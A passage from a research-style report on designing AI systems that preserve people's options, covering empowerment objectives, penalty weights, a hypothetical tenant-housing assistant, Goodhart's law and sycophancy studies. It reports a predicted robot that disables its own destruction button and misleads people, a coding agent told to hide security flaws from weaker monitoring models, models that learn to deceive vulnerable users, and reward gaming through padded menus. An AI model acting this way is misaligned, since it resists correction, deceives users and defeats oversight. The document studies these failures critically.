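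*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility preservation, which protects futures only in the sense of the agent's own options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had already proposed a remedy. Their system receives an extra reward when it finishes its task, based on how well others could do from the state it leaves behind. One version, leaving out discounting, is

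α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start))

Each V is a guess about how much someone else could achieve from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. Because of the minimum, the system loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. Some other versions drop the minimum, so the system also gains reward for actively helping. Others base the reward only on the person who would be worst off.

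The guesses need not identify particular people, although a developer can give each person a separate coefficient. The system may still harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it, since each V is a total. Because the extra reward arrives only at the end, a system that expected a bad score might never finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that a system following the best strategy will finish if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting and finishing is always possible.

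Their test world is a simulated workshop where the factory has only one key and agents can store that key in only two places. They also describe an agent that takes a tool from the shared shed and carries it all shift, long after its last use. A reward at the end would not discourage this if the agent returned the tool before leaving, so they add a version of the reward that counts what others gain or lose while the agent is working.

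### What a system would do to preserve people's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* goes further and makes people's power the system's only objective. It measures that power with the metric that counts roughly how many goals a person could attain. The paper has no experiments, but it works out how such a system would behave in simple cases.

The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%. The robot does best to ask her to confirm once. If her two answers differ, she starts again, so the robot makes a mistake only if she gives the wrong answer twice in a row. She eventually gets what she wanted about 99% of the time instead of 90%. A second confirmation would lose more value through delay than it would gain by preventing mistakes. The robot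 would also make binding promises about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it, unless they depended on it heavily or paused it very often. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of the power its help gives them. This is close to the failure in the Correction test, and it is a serious defect for a developer who needs to be able to remove a faulty system. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave, if that helped them coordinate. The paper suggests an extra penalty for this, based on the gap between what people believe about each other and the robot's own model of them.

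### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used people's control as a training signal for language models. Their method, Empower, trains assistants that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. They wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

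The method prepares training data in four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, for as long as the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest the text up to that point and then stop.

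In symbols, the method picks the largest number of tokens i for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.30. The running product is 0.90, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.25. With η at 0.32, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The programmer's empowerment here is the influence her next token has on the rest of the program, and it can't exceed how unpredictable that token is. Typing predictable text therefore gives her little control, and she loses little if the assistant types it for her. Unpredictable text may not matter much either, since a variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

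Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 programmers, who spent 15 minutes with it and 15 minutes with a comparison assistant, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
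| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and less frequent, so participants may have liked it only because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions at random points would have tested that explanation.

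The simulated tests did include assistants trained on fixed or random lengths. A language model, Gemma 3, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With the smallest of the three assistant models, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, which may have made its next steps unusually easy to predict, but Empower still did better than the alternatives when a Llama model played the programmer. The simulations also used a stricter threshold, the one in the example above, while the human study set η at 4, which allows suggestions with a probability as low as 6%.

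Empower does not fit the general formula for a penalty, because it has no baseline and does not measure a loss of options. It infers where the programmer's decisions are from how predictable the text is, and does not record what else the programmer could have written. This could be a problem outside programming. If nearly everyone who fills in a certain form ticks the same box, an assistant trained this way would tick it for the next person too, even though the choice may be important to her.

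*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores how well language-model assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through action. The results suggest that training assistants to follow instructions can conflict with supporting agency. A developer could use such a benchmark as part of a penalty, since it scores what the assistant does in a conversation, but it does not measure the options people have afterwards.

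### When helping one person restricts another

A system that protects its user's options may take away someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, to measure this. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and when either reaches its goal, a new one appears elsewhere.

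The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither training signal included the bystander. After training, they measured the bystander's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and compared it with the level when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost control: user's empowerment maximised | Layouts where the bystander lost control: user's goal inferred |
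|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because its movements looked like noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. Giving an assistant more ability did not always increase the harm, because one that could move any box had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

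Some of the harm came from ordinary behaviour. One assistant pushed boxes towards a bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

These rates describe only the test worlds. The layout generator puts some boxes around the user's starting point and keeps the others off the bystander's shortest route, so the user has more to gain from moving boxes than the bystander does. The definition also counts any loss of control, however small. If the researchers applied it literally, an assistant with no real effect on the bystander could produce a loss in about half the layouts by chance, and only rates far from 50% would be good evidence of a real effect.

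Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached its goals more often, but the user did so significantly less often. The researchers weighted both agents equally and point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. An assistant in a busy place would also need to know what every bystander can do.

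Suppose the robot in the locked-door example unlocks the door but carries the woman from room to room on its own schedule. She visits all four rooms, so a measure based only on whether she can end up in each one would show no loss. Yang and colleagues use empowerment because it falls when a person's own actions stop making a difference.

### Setting the weight

In the locked-door example, suppose the robot's faster cleaning is worth 0.3 to it. The penalty for reducing the woman's reach is β × 0.75, so the robot leaves the door open if β is above 0.4. In real products, nobody knows these numbers beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score that reflected what the designers wanted and was hidden from the agent. A developer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly.

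If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the system does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' tests, finishing the task made every extra goal unattainable, so the final reward was 1 − λ. No agent with λ above 1 finished. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the system becomes effective, but this may not always work. In one *SafeLife 1.0* task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped the agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

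A developer can also adjust the weight while the system is running. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this rule after every action:

new weight = old weight + step × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and the target is the rate of harm the developer will accept. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, each harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore stays level when one action in 20 does harm.

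Overman and Bayati prove that the harm rate after n actions is at most

target + ((w − w₀) / step + 1) / n

where w₀ is the starting weight and w is a weight high enough to make the system always choose a safe default action. With w at 1 and w₀ at 0, the rate could be as high as 16% over the first 100 actions, but no more than 6.1% over the first 1,000. If people report harm up to D actions late, the limit rises by D/n.

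The researchers tested the rule on 300 real software problems. In about half of them, they had secretly told a coding agent to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution, and weaker models scored how suspicious each solution looked. The system chose a flawed solution 5.0% of the time with a target of 5%, and 9.7% of the time with a target of 10%. At the 5% target it solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the safe default and 29.0% with no penalty.

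To apply the rule to people's options, a developer needs a default action that takes nothing away and a way to notice losses, such as regularly asking users what they can no longer do. Overman and Bayati warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5% target may be acceptable if the harm is leaving one class off a list, but it would be useless for a decision that could close a town's only bus line, because the weight would go up only after the line had closed.

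For losses like that, a developer can put people's options first and use the task only to choose among the actions that remain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* applies this order to harm to the people a system cares for. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and others, which put the task first and reduced side effects only within a set limit on lost performance. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a rule that people's power must never fall below its starting level, but notes that sometimes no available action satisfies it.

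### Predicting what people could do

Any penalty for reducing people's options depends on a model of what people can do, and training may reward the system for errors in that model. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that the woman can climb out of the bedroom window, the robot gets a much smaller penalty for locking the door. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate models of people. A partial safeguard is to train the model of people separately, on data about what people managed to do, without using the system's reward.

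Relative reachability also takes much more computation as the environment grows, because it compares every possible state with every other. A building with 20 doors, each locked or unlocked, has more than a million possible states, even without counting where people are. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds and suggest using a representative sample of states, giving more weight to the states people value most. Attainable utility preservation needs only one estimate per goal, so a developer could replace its random goals with a few dozen options that people have said matter to them. The estimates would have to describe what those people, rather than the system, could achieve.

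### Help that closes options

People often ask a system to close options, for example by locking the front door at night, cancelling a subscription, or accepting one job offer and declining another. A penalty that ignored these requests would make the system less likely to carry them out. The developer can exempt closures that the person asked for and require confirmation for those that are hard to reverse. The exemption has to depend on a record that the system can't write itself, and a system that earns reward from closures might still learn to persuade people to request them.

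Exempting requests doesn't resolve cases that involve other people. When an assistant books the last place in a pottery class for its user, everyone else loses that option. A strict penalty would stop it from ever booking a last place, although somebody has to have it. The developer could exempt losses that result from fair competition for a limited supply and still penalise others, such as those caused by reserving places the user will never take. The developer would then need a view of what counts as fair, which none of these formulas contains.

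### Doors that were already locked

If the bedroom door was already locked when the robot arrived, the robot would receive no penalty for leaving it locked under any of the three baselines. With a penalty on all changes, unlocking the door would be penalised as much as locking it was in the earlier example, because the woman's reach would change by the same amount, 0.75, but as a gain. The penalty should cover only losses in people's options, though penalising gains in the system's own options makes sense because it discourages the system from resisting shutdown or gathering power.

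Under the stepwise baseline, if the robot locks the door on Monday, it receives a penalty only once, because from Tuesday the baseline includes the locked door. The robot then has no reason to unlock the door, even if Monday's penalty was too small or the lock was a mistake. A developer could keep a list of options the system has removed and continue to penalise it for each one until it restores the option or the person says she no longer wants it.

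In the town where 80 of 100 residents can't get to an evening class, an assistant could leave all 80 in that position without being penalised. To train it to help them, the developer has to either reward gains as well, as some of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' versions do, or measure losses against what people ought to be able to do. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is one candidate for that standard. Rewarding gains brings back the risk that the system will add options nobody wants because they are easy to provide. Using a list means someone has to decide what belongs on it, and the 80 residents should have a say in that.

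## Using the signals together and testing whether they still work

A developer who collects several of these signals about the same people can use each to fill gaps in the others. One example, which uses made-up figures, is an assistant that helps tenants find homes.

### An assistant for tenants

Suppose a city's housing office runs an AI assistant that searches for flats. In one month, 1,000 tenants with housing vouchers use it, and 60 of them rent in the north of the city, where the schools are better. A system trained only on these choices would estimate that 6% of voucher holders want to live in the north.

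The menu log shows that the assistant listed a northern home for 300 of the 1,000 tenants. For another 600, it found suitable homes in the north but dropped them before answering. For the last 100, it found no northern homes they could afford. Of the 300 tenants who saw a northern home, 60 (20%) rented one.

The log can't explain why the other 240 tenants who saw a northern home rented elsewhere. A survey asks them, and for simplicity suppose they all answer:

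| Could you have rented it? | Would you have liked to? | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 90 |
| No | Yes | 110 |
| No | No | 40 |

Most of the 110 say the landlord refused their voucher. If the answers are accurate, only 150 of the 300 could have rented in the north. Of those, 60 did and 90 declined, so take-up was 40%. That figure may not hold for the other 700 tenants, because the assistant may have shown northern homes to the people it predicted would like them.

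Refusals on this scale are realistic. For *A Pilot Study of Landlord Acceptance of Housing Choice Vouchers*, Cunningham, Galvez and colleagues (2018) searched more than 341,000 online advertisements in five US areas to find 8,735 homes that looked affordable with a voucher. When testers phoned landlords, 78% refused vouchers in Fort Worth, 76% in Los Angeles and 15% in Washington, D.C.

The survey leaves a doubt about tenants who say they don't want to live in the north, since some may have given up on the idea. The next month, the office takes 600 voucher holders who say this and randomly assigns 200 to each of three arms:

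| Help with landlords and viewings | Rented in the north |
|---|---|
| None | 8 (4%) |
| For homes anywhere in the city | 28 (14%) |
| For northern homes only | 38 (19%) |

Help with homes anywhere raised the share by 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 16. So a learner could treat each "not interested" as roughly 10% likely to hide a barrier. The middle arm, which the Seattle housing trial lacked, helps separate the effect of removing a barrier from the effect of steering. The further 5 points in the last arm may be due to steering or chance.

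The developer can now write a penalty that protects people's actual chances of getting a home. Suppose the earlier results suggest that a tenant has a 40% chance of getting a home in the north, 70% in the centre and 90% in the south. The assistant could save time by sending her full credit history to every landlord at the start, but this would cut her chance in the north to 10%. Her average chance across the three areas would fall by 0.1. If the time saved adds 0.05 to the assistant's reward, a penalty weight above 0.5 will stop it from sending the history. A penalty based on the number of advertisements would not detect the loss, because that number would stay the same.

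A real log should also record where the assistant searched, because homes in areas it never searched won't appear even in the filtered-out field. Lo found that a renter's name or voucher made almost no difference to which homes models picked, but the models had to pick from a fixed list. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) let seven older models choose the areas themselves in four US cities. In every city, at least one model steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered White buyers towards areas with more White residents. More models typically steered buyers when they were told what the buyer wanted.

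### When two signals disagree

Suppose six months later the assistant lists nine northern homes per voucher holder instead of five. Over the same period, the share of voucher holders who say in a survey that they wanted a northern home but couldn't get one rises from 40% to 48%. People appear to have more options according to the log but fewer according to the survey.

Both records may be accurate, because the log covers what the assistant offered and the survey covers what tenants could rent. Neither shows how many of the listed landlords accept vouchers, which the housing office can find out by phoning the landlords of 200 randomly chosen listings each month.

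- If acceptance fell from 70% to 35%, the number of usable homes per tenant fell from 3.5 to about 3.2, and the survey was the better guide.
- If acceptance stayed at 70%, the number rose from 3.5 to 6.3. The survey result then needs another explanation, such as higher expectations or a change in who replied.

Something like the first case happened in Washington, D.C., after the city raised the maximum rent that vouchers would cover in some expensive neighbourhoods. According to the Lab for Economic Opportunities' *Lessons Learned Landlord Responses to Housing Vouchers*, listings on a website for voucher holders grew by 126% more there than in neighbourhoods where the maximum stayed the same. But most landlords became no more willing to accept vouchers.

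When no outside check is possible, a developer should give more weight to the signal that measures the disputed point directly. The developer should also consider whether the system could influence the signal. If the assistant wrote the log and earned reward for longer menus, the developer has good reason to trust the survey more.

### Four uses of the same data

A system can use the same records in four ways. One is as input to a preference model, which predicts which options people prefer and often later supplies part of the reward.

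| Use | In the tenant case | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to a preference model | Don't count a home as rejected if its landlord refused the voucher | It corrects mistakes about what people like | It gives the assistant no reason to find more options |
| Term in the reward | Reward each additional home the tenant could rent | It gives the assistant a reason to widen people's options | The assistant may find ways to raise the score without helping anyone |
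| Hard limit | Never send a credit history without permission | The assistant can't trade it against speed | It suits only rules that software can check |
| Audit only | Phone a sample of landlords and keep the results out of training | The assistant gains nothing by gaming it | It changes nothing unless somebody acts on the results |

Hard limits reliably prevent violations but do much less to stop models overlooking better options. When Lo used ordinary code to remove every home that broke a renter's requirements, violations stopped, but the loss from overlooked better homes fell by only 11%. Lo also recommends using code to sort the homes when the renter's rule is exact, because telling models precisely how to minimise the rent made almost no difference to what they picked.

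An audit can become a target even if the system never trains on it, because the developer may use the scores to choose between versions. Suppose a developer audits 20 equally good versions of the assistant, and chance typically moves each score by 3 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 5.6 points above the average through luck alone. The developer should test that version again on fresh data before believing the improvement.

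The developer can sensibly use most of the logs and survey answers to train the preference model and turn the clearest rules into hard limits. A reward for wider options is worth adding if the assistant otherwise doesn't look for them. The developer should set aside some tenants and landlord calls for the audit from the start, because data the system has already trained on can't provide an independent check.

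### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this happens, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. All four could affect a reward for the number of homes on a menu:

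- Regressional: the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck. A basketball team that picks players by height alone has this problem.
- Extremal: a pattern that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Ten homes may be better than two, but 500 are probably not better than ten.
- Causal: something else produces both the measure and the goal. Tenants with long menus may do well because their area has many empty flats, and adding listings doesn't empty any more.
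- Adversarial: the system manipulates the measure, for example by listing homes that don't exist.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible outputs, one of which is rare and bad but scores well. In a version where the choice is between menus, the reward is 60% of a menu's true worth plus 40% of a score for length.

| Menu | Share before training | True worth | Length score | Reward |
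|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied homes the tenant could rent | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Near-copies of one such home | 49% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Padded with homes nobody can rent | 2% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

Training multiplies each menu's share by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller λ means stronger training.

| | Before training | Moderate training (λ = 0.1) | Strong training (λ = 0.02) |
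|---|---|---|---|
| Padded menus | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true worth | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between reward and true worth | 0.82 | 0.13 | −1.00 |

Moderate training improves the menus, but strong training makes them worse than they were at the start. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) likewise argues that the usual training charts for chatbots can't reveal this failure and that only a separate evaluation can. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in language models, but warned that their 2022 results might not hold for models capable of manipulating the score, which theirs were not.

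The correlation in the last row gives an earlier warning, because it drops while the menus are still improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking it over a moving window. To do this, the developer needs to know the true worth of a sample of menus, which landlord calls could help estimate. But a falling correlation can be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the score becomes less informative while the real goal still reaches its maximum.

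Optimising hard for a measure can either stop helping or do damage, depending on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the problem stays mild. If very large errors are more common than very large real improvements, the highest scores can come with the worst outcomes. Rewarding longer menus of options may well be an example of the second case, because an assistant can invent housing listings much faster than a city can build homes.

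### A test for each failure

Each of the four signals fails in its own way once a system earns reward from it, so each needs its own test.

| What the system earns reward for | How it could cheat | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer menus in the log | Pad them with options nobody can use | Try to take up a random sample of the listed options |
| Fewer unmet wants in the survey | Persuade users that they lack nothing | Have someone else run the survey, and ask some users beforehand |
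| High take-up of added options | Add whatever people will use most | Compare with options people had asked for, and ask months later if they are glad |
| Few losses under the penalty | Shift losses to people or periods outside the measure | Survey non-users, and check again at later dates |

Padded menus already exist in US health insurance. *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), describes "ghost" providers who appear in an insurer's directory but treat none of its patients. Cronkite News (2025) reports that 55% of the behavioural health providers listed in the privately run Medicare plans it examined, and 28% in the Medicaid plans, had provided no services for a year. Almost three-quarters of these inactive providers should not have been in the directories. Insurers may have just failed to update the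 lists, but patients have the same trouble finding care whether or not the padding is deliberate.

The US government's remedy is a good model for an audit. eCFR's *§ 438.68 Network adequacy standards* requires states to hire an independent organisation to run annual "secret shopper" surveys of Medicaid directories. The organisation checks a random sample of entries for details such as whether each provider is still in the network and taking new patients. The requirement applies to contract periods starting in July 2028 or later.

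The developer could also test the assistant's choices with random menus. For 1% of requests, the assistant would show homes drawn at random from all the suitable ones, and the developer would keep the results out of training. If tenants rent from these menus as often as from the assistant's longer ones, the assistant's selection adds little. In Lo's audit, the homes that models picked cost on average $498 a month more than the best available picks, while random picks cost only $261 more. But two-thirds of the random picks broke one of the renter's requirements, and some were probably cheaper for that reason, so a fair test should draw only from suitable homes.

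There is a realistic danger that AI systems will learn to steer what users say. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved well with the rest. Checking average ratings or a handful of conversations could easily miss this.

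The official survey of US hospital patients has some useful safeguards. HCAHPS (2022) explains that the survey goes to a random sample of patients between 48 hours and six weeks after they leave hospital. Fields Research's *Roles and Responsibilities* notes that hospitals must not try to influence the answers, though approved hospitals may collect the data themselves. An AI developer should leave data collection to someone else.

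The outside organisation can also ask a random half of tenants what they want before they use the assistant, and the other half afterwards. If those asked afterwards report far fewer unmet wants, but landlord calls show no increase in usable homes, the assistant may be talking people out of what they wanted. It may also be giving them accurate but discouraging information, so someone should read a sample of the conversations.

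The sleep campaign that kept people on a video app at night showed that high take-up can mislead too. A tenants' assistant might add flats with a free first month because people sign for them quickly. To test this, the developer can offer some tenants the homes the assistant adds and offer other tenants the kind of homes that tenants had asked for beforehand. If the assistant's additions have higher take-up but fewer tenants are glad of them six months later, the reward favours the wrong homes.

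An assistant could protect its users' options by booking every viewing in the north, which would leave other tenants in the position of the bystanders in the grid worlds. If the developer measures options after six months, the assistant could also favour leases with a steep rent increase after a year. Independent researchers should therefore survey tenants who don't use the assistant as well as those who do, and survey some users again after two or three years. Comparing cities where few tenants use the assistant with cities where many do would help to show whether non-users are losing options.

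### Why approval ratings can't do this checking

Thumbs-up ratings cost far less than landlord calls and follow-up surveys. But people can only rate what they notice, so a tenant who never saw a cheaper flat has no reason to complain. There is also evidence that people approve of some answers that may be against their interests.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

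The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret. For example, some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately wished they hadn't. This is a reason to ask people later, when they have seen the consequences.

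The ratings don't show that users liked these conversations because of the disempowerment potential. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same request. Experiments provide better evidence on one part of the problem, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Most participants who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. But after three weeks of using sycophantic AI, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

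A preference model may not catch the problem either. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set of answers. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests such a model would provide little protection.

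Sharma and colleagues measured what happens within a single conversation and left for future work how AI may narrow the range of actions available to people. The low rates of severe potential they found therefore don't measure how often assistants leave people with fewer options.

### What HumanAgencyBench measures

A benchmark can test an assistant without relying on users' approval. *HumanAgencyBench* covers six behaviours. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated requests and rated their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500 from the best 2,000. o3 scores the assistant's answers, starting each at ten points and deducting points for specified faults. For instance, an answer loses seven points if it gives a student the solution when the student asked only for guidance.

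The table shows the average scores of 25 models, the newest of which date from 2025.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in the request | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
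| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or a professional adviser | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25%). Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, whereas Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

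To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people assess 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader, o3, had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human score, while individual people had an agreement of 0.32 with the average of the others. o3 therefore agreed with the group more than a typical person did, but people disagree so much about agency that this doesn't show its scores are right. The tests are also only in English and each cover one request and one reply, so they miss influence that builds up over weeks.

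The researchers say developers should not use the scores as targets for optimisation, so the benchmark fits best among the audits. But none of its six behaviours concerns which options the user had. An assistant could get full marks for asking a tenant about her budget, respecting her wish for a palindromic house number and leaving the decision to her, even if it omitted every home in the north. A seventh test could give the model a list of homes that suit a simulated tenant and deduct points when it omits one that is better in every respect than a home it recommends.
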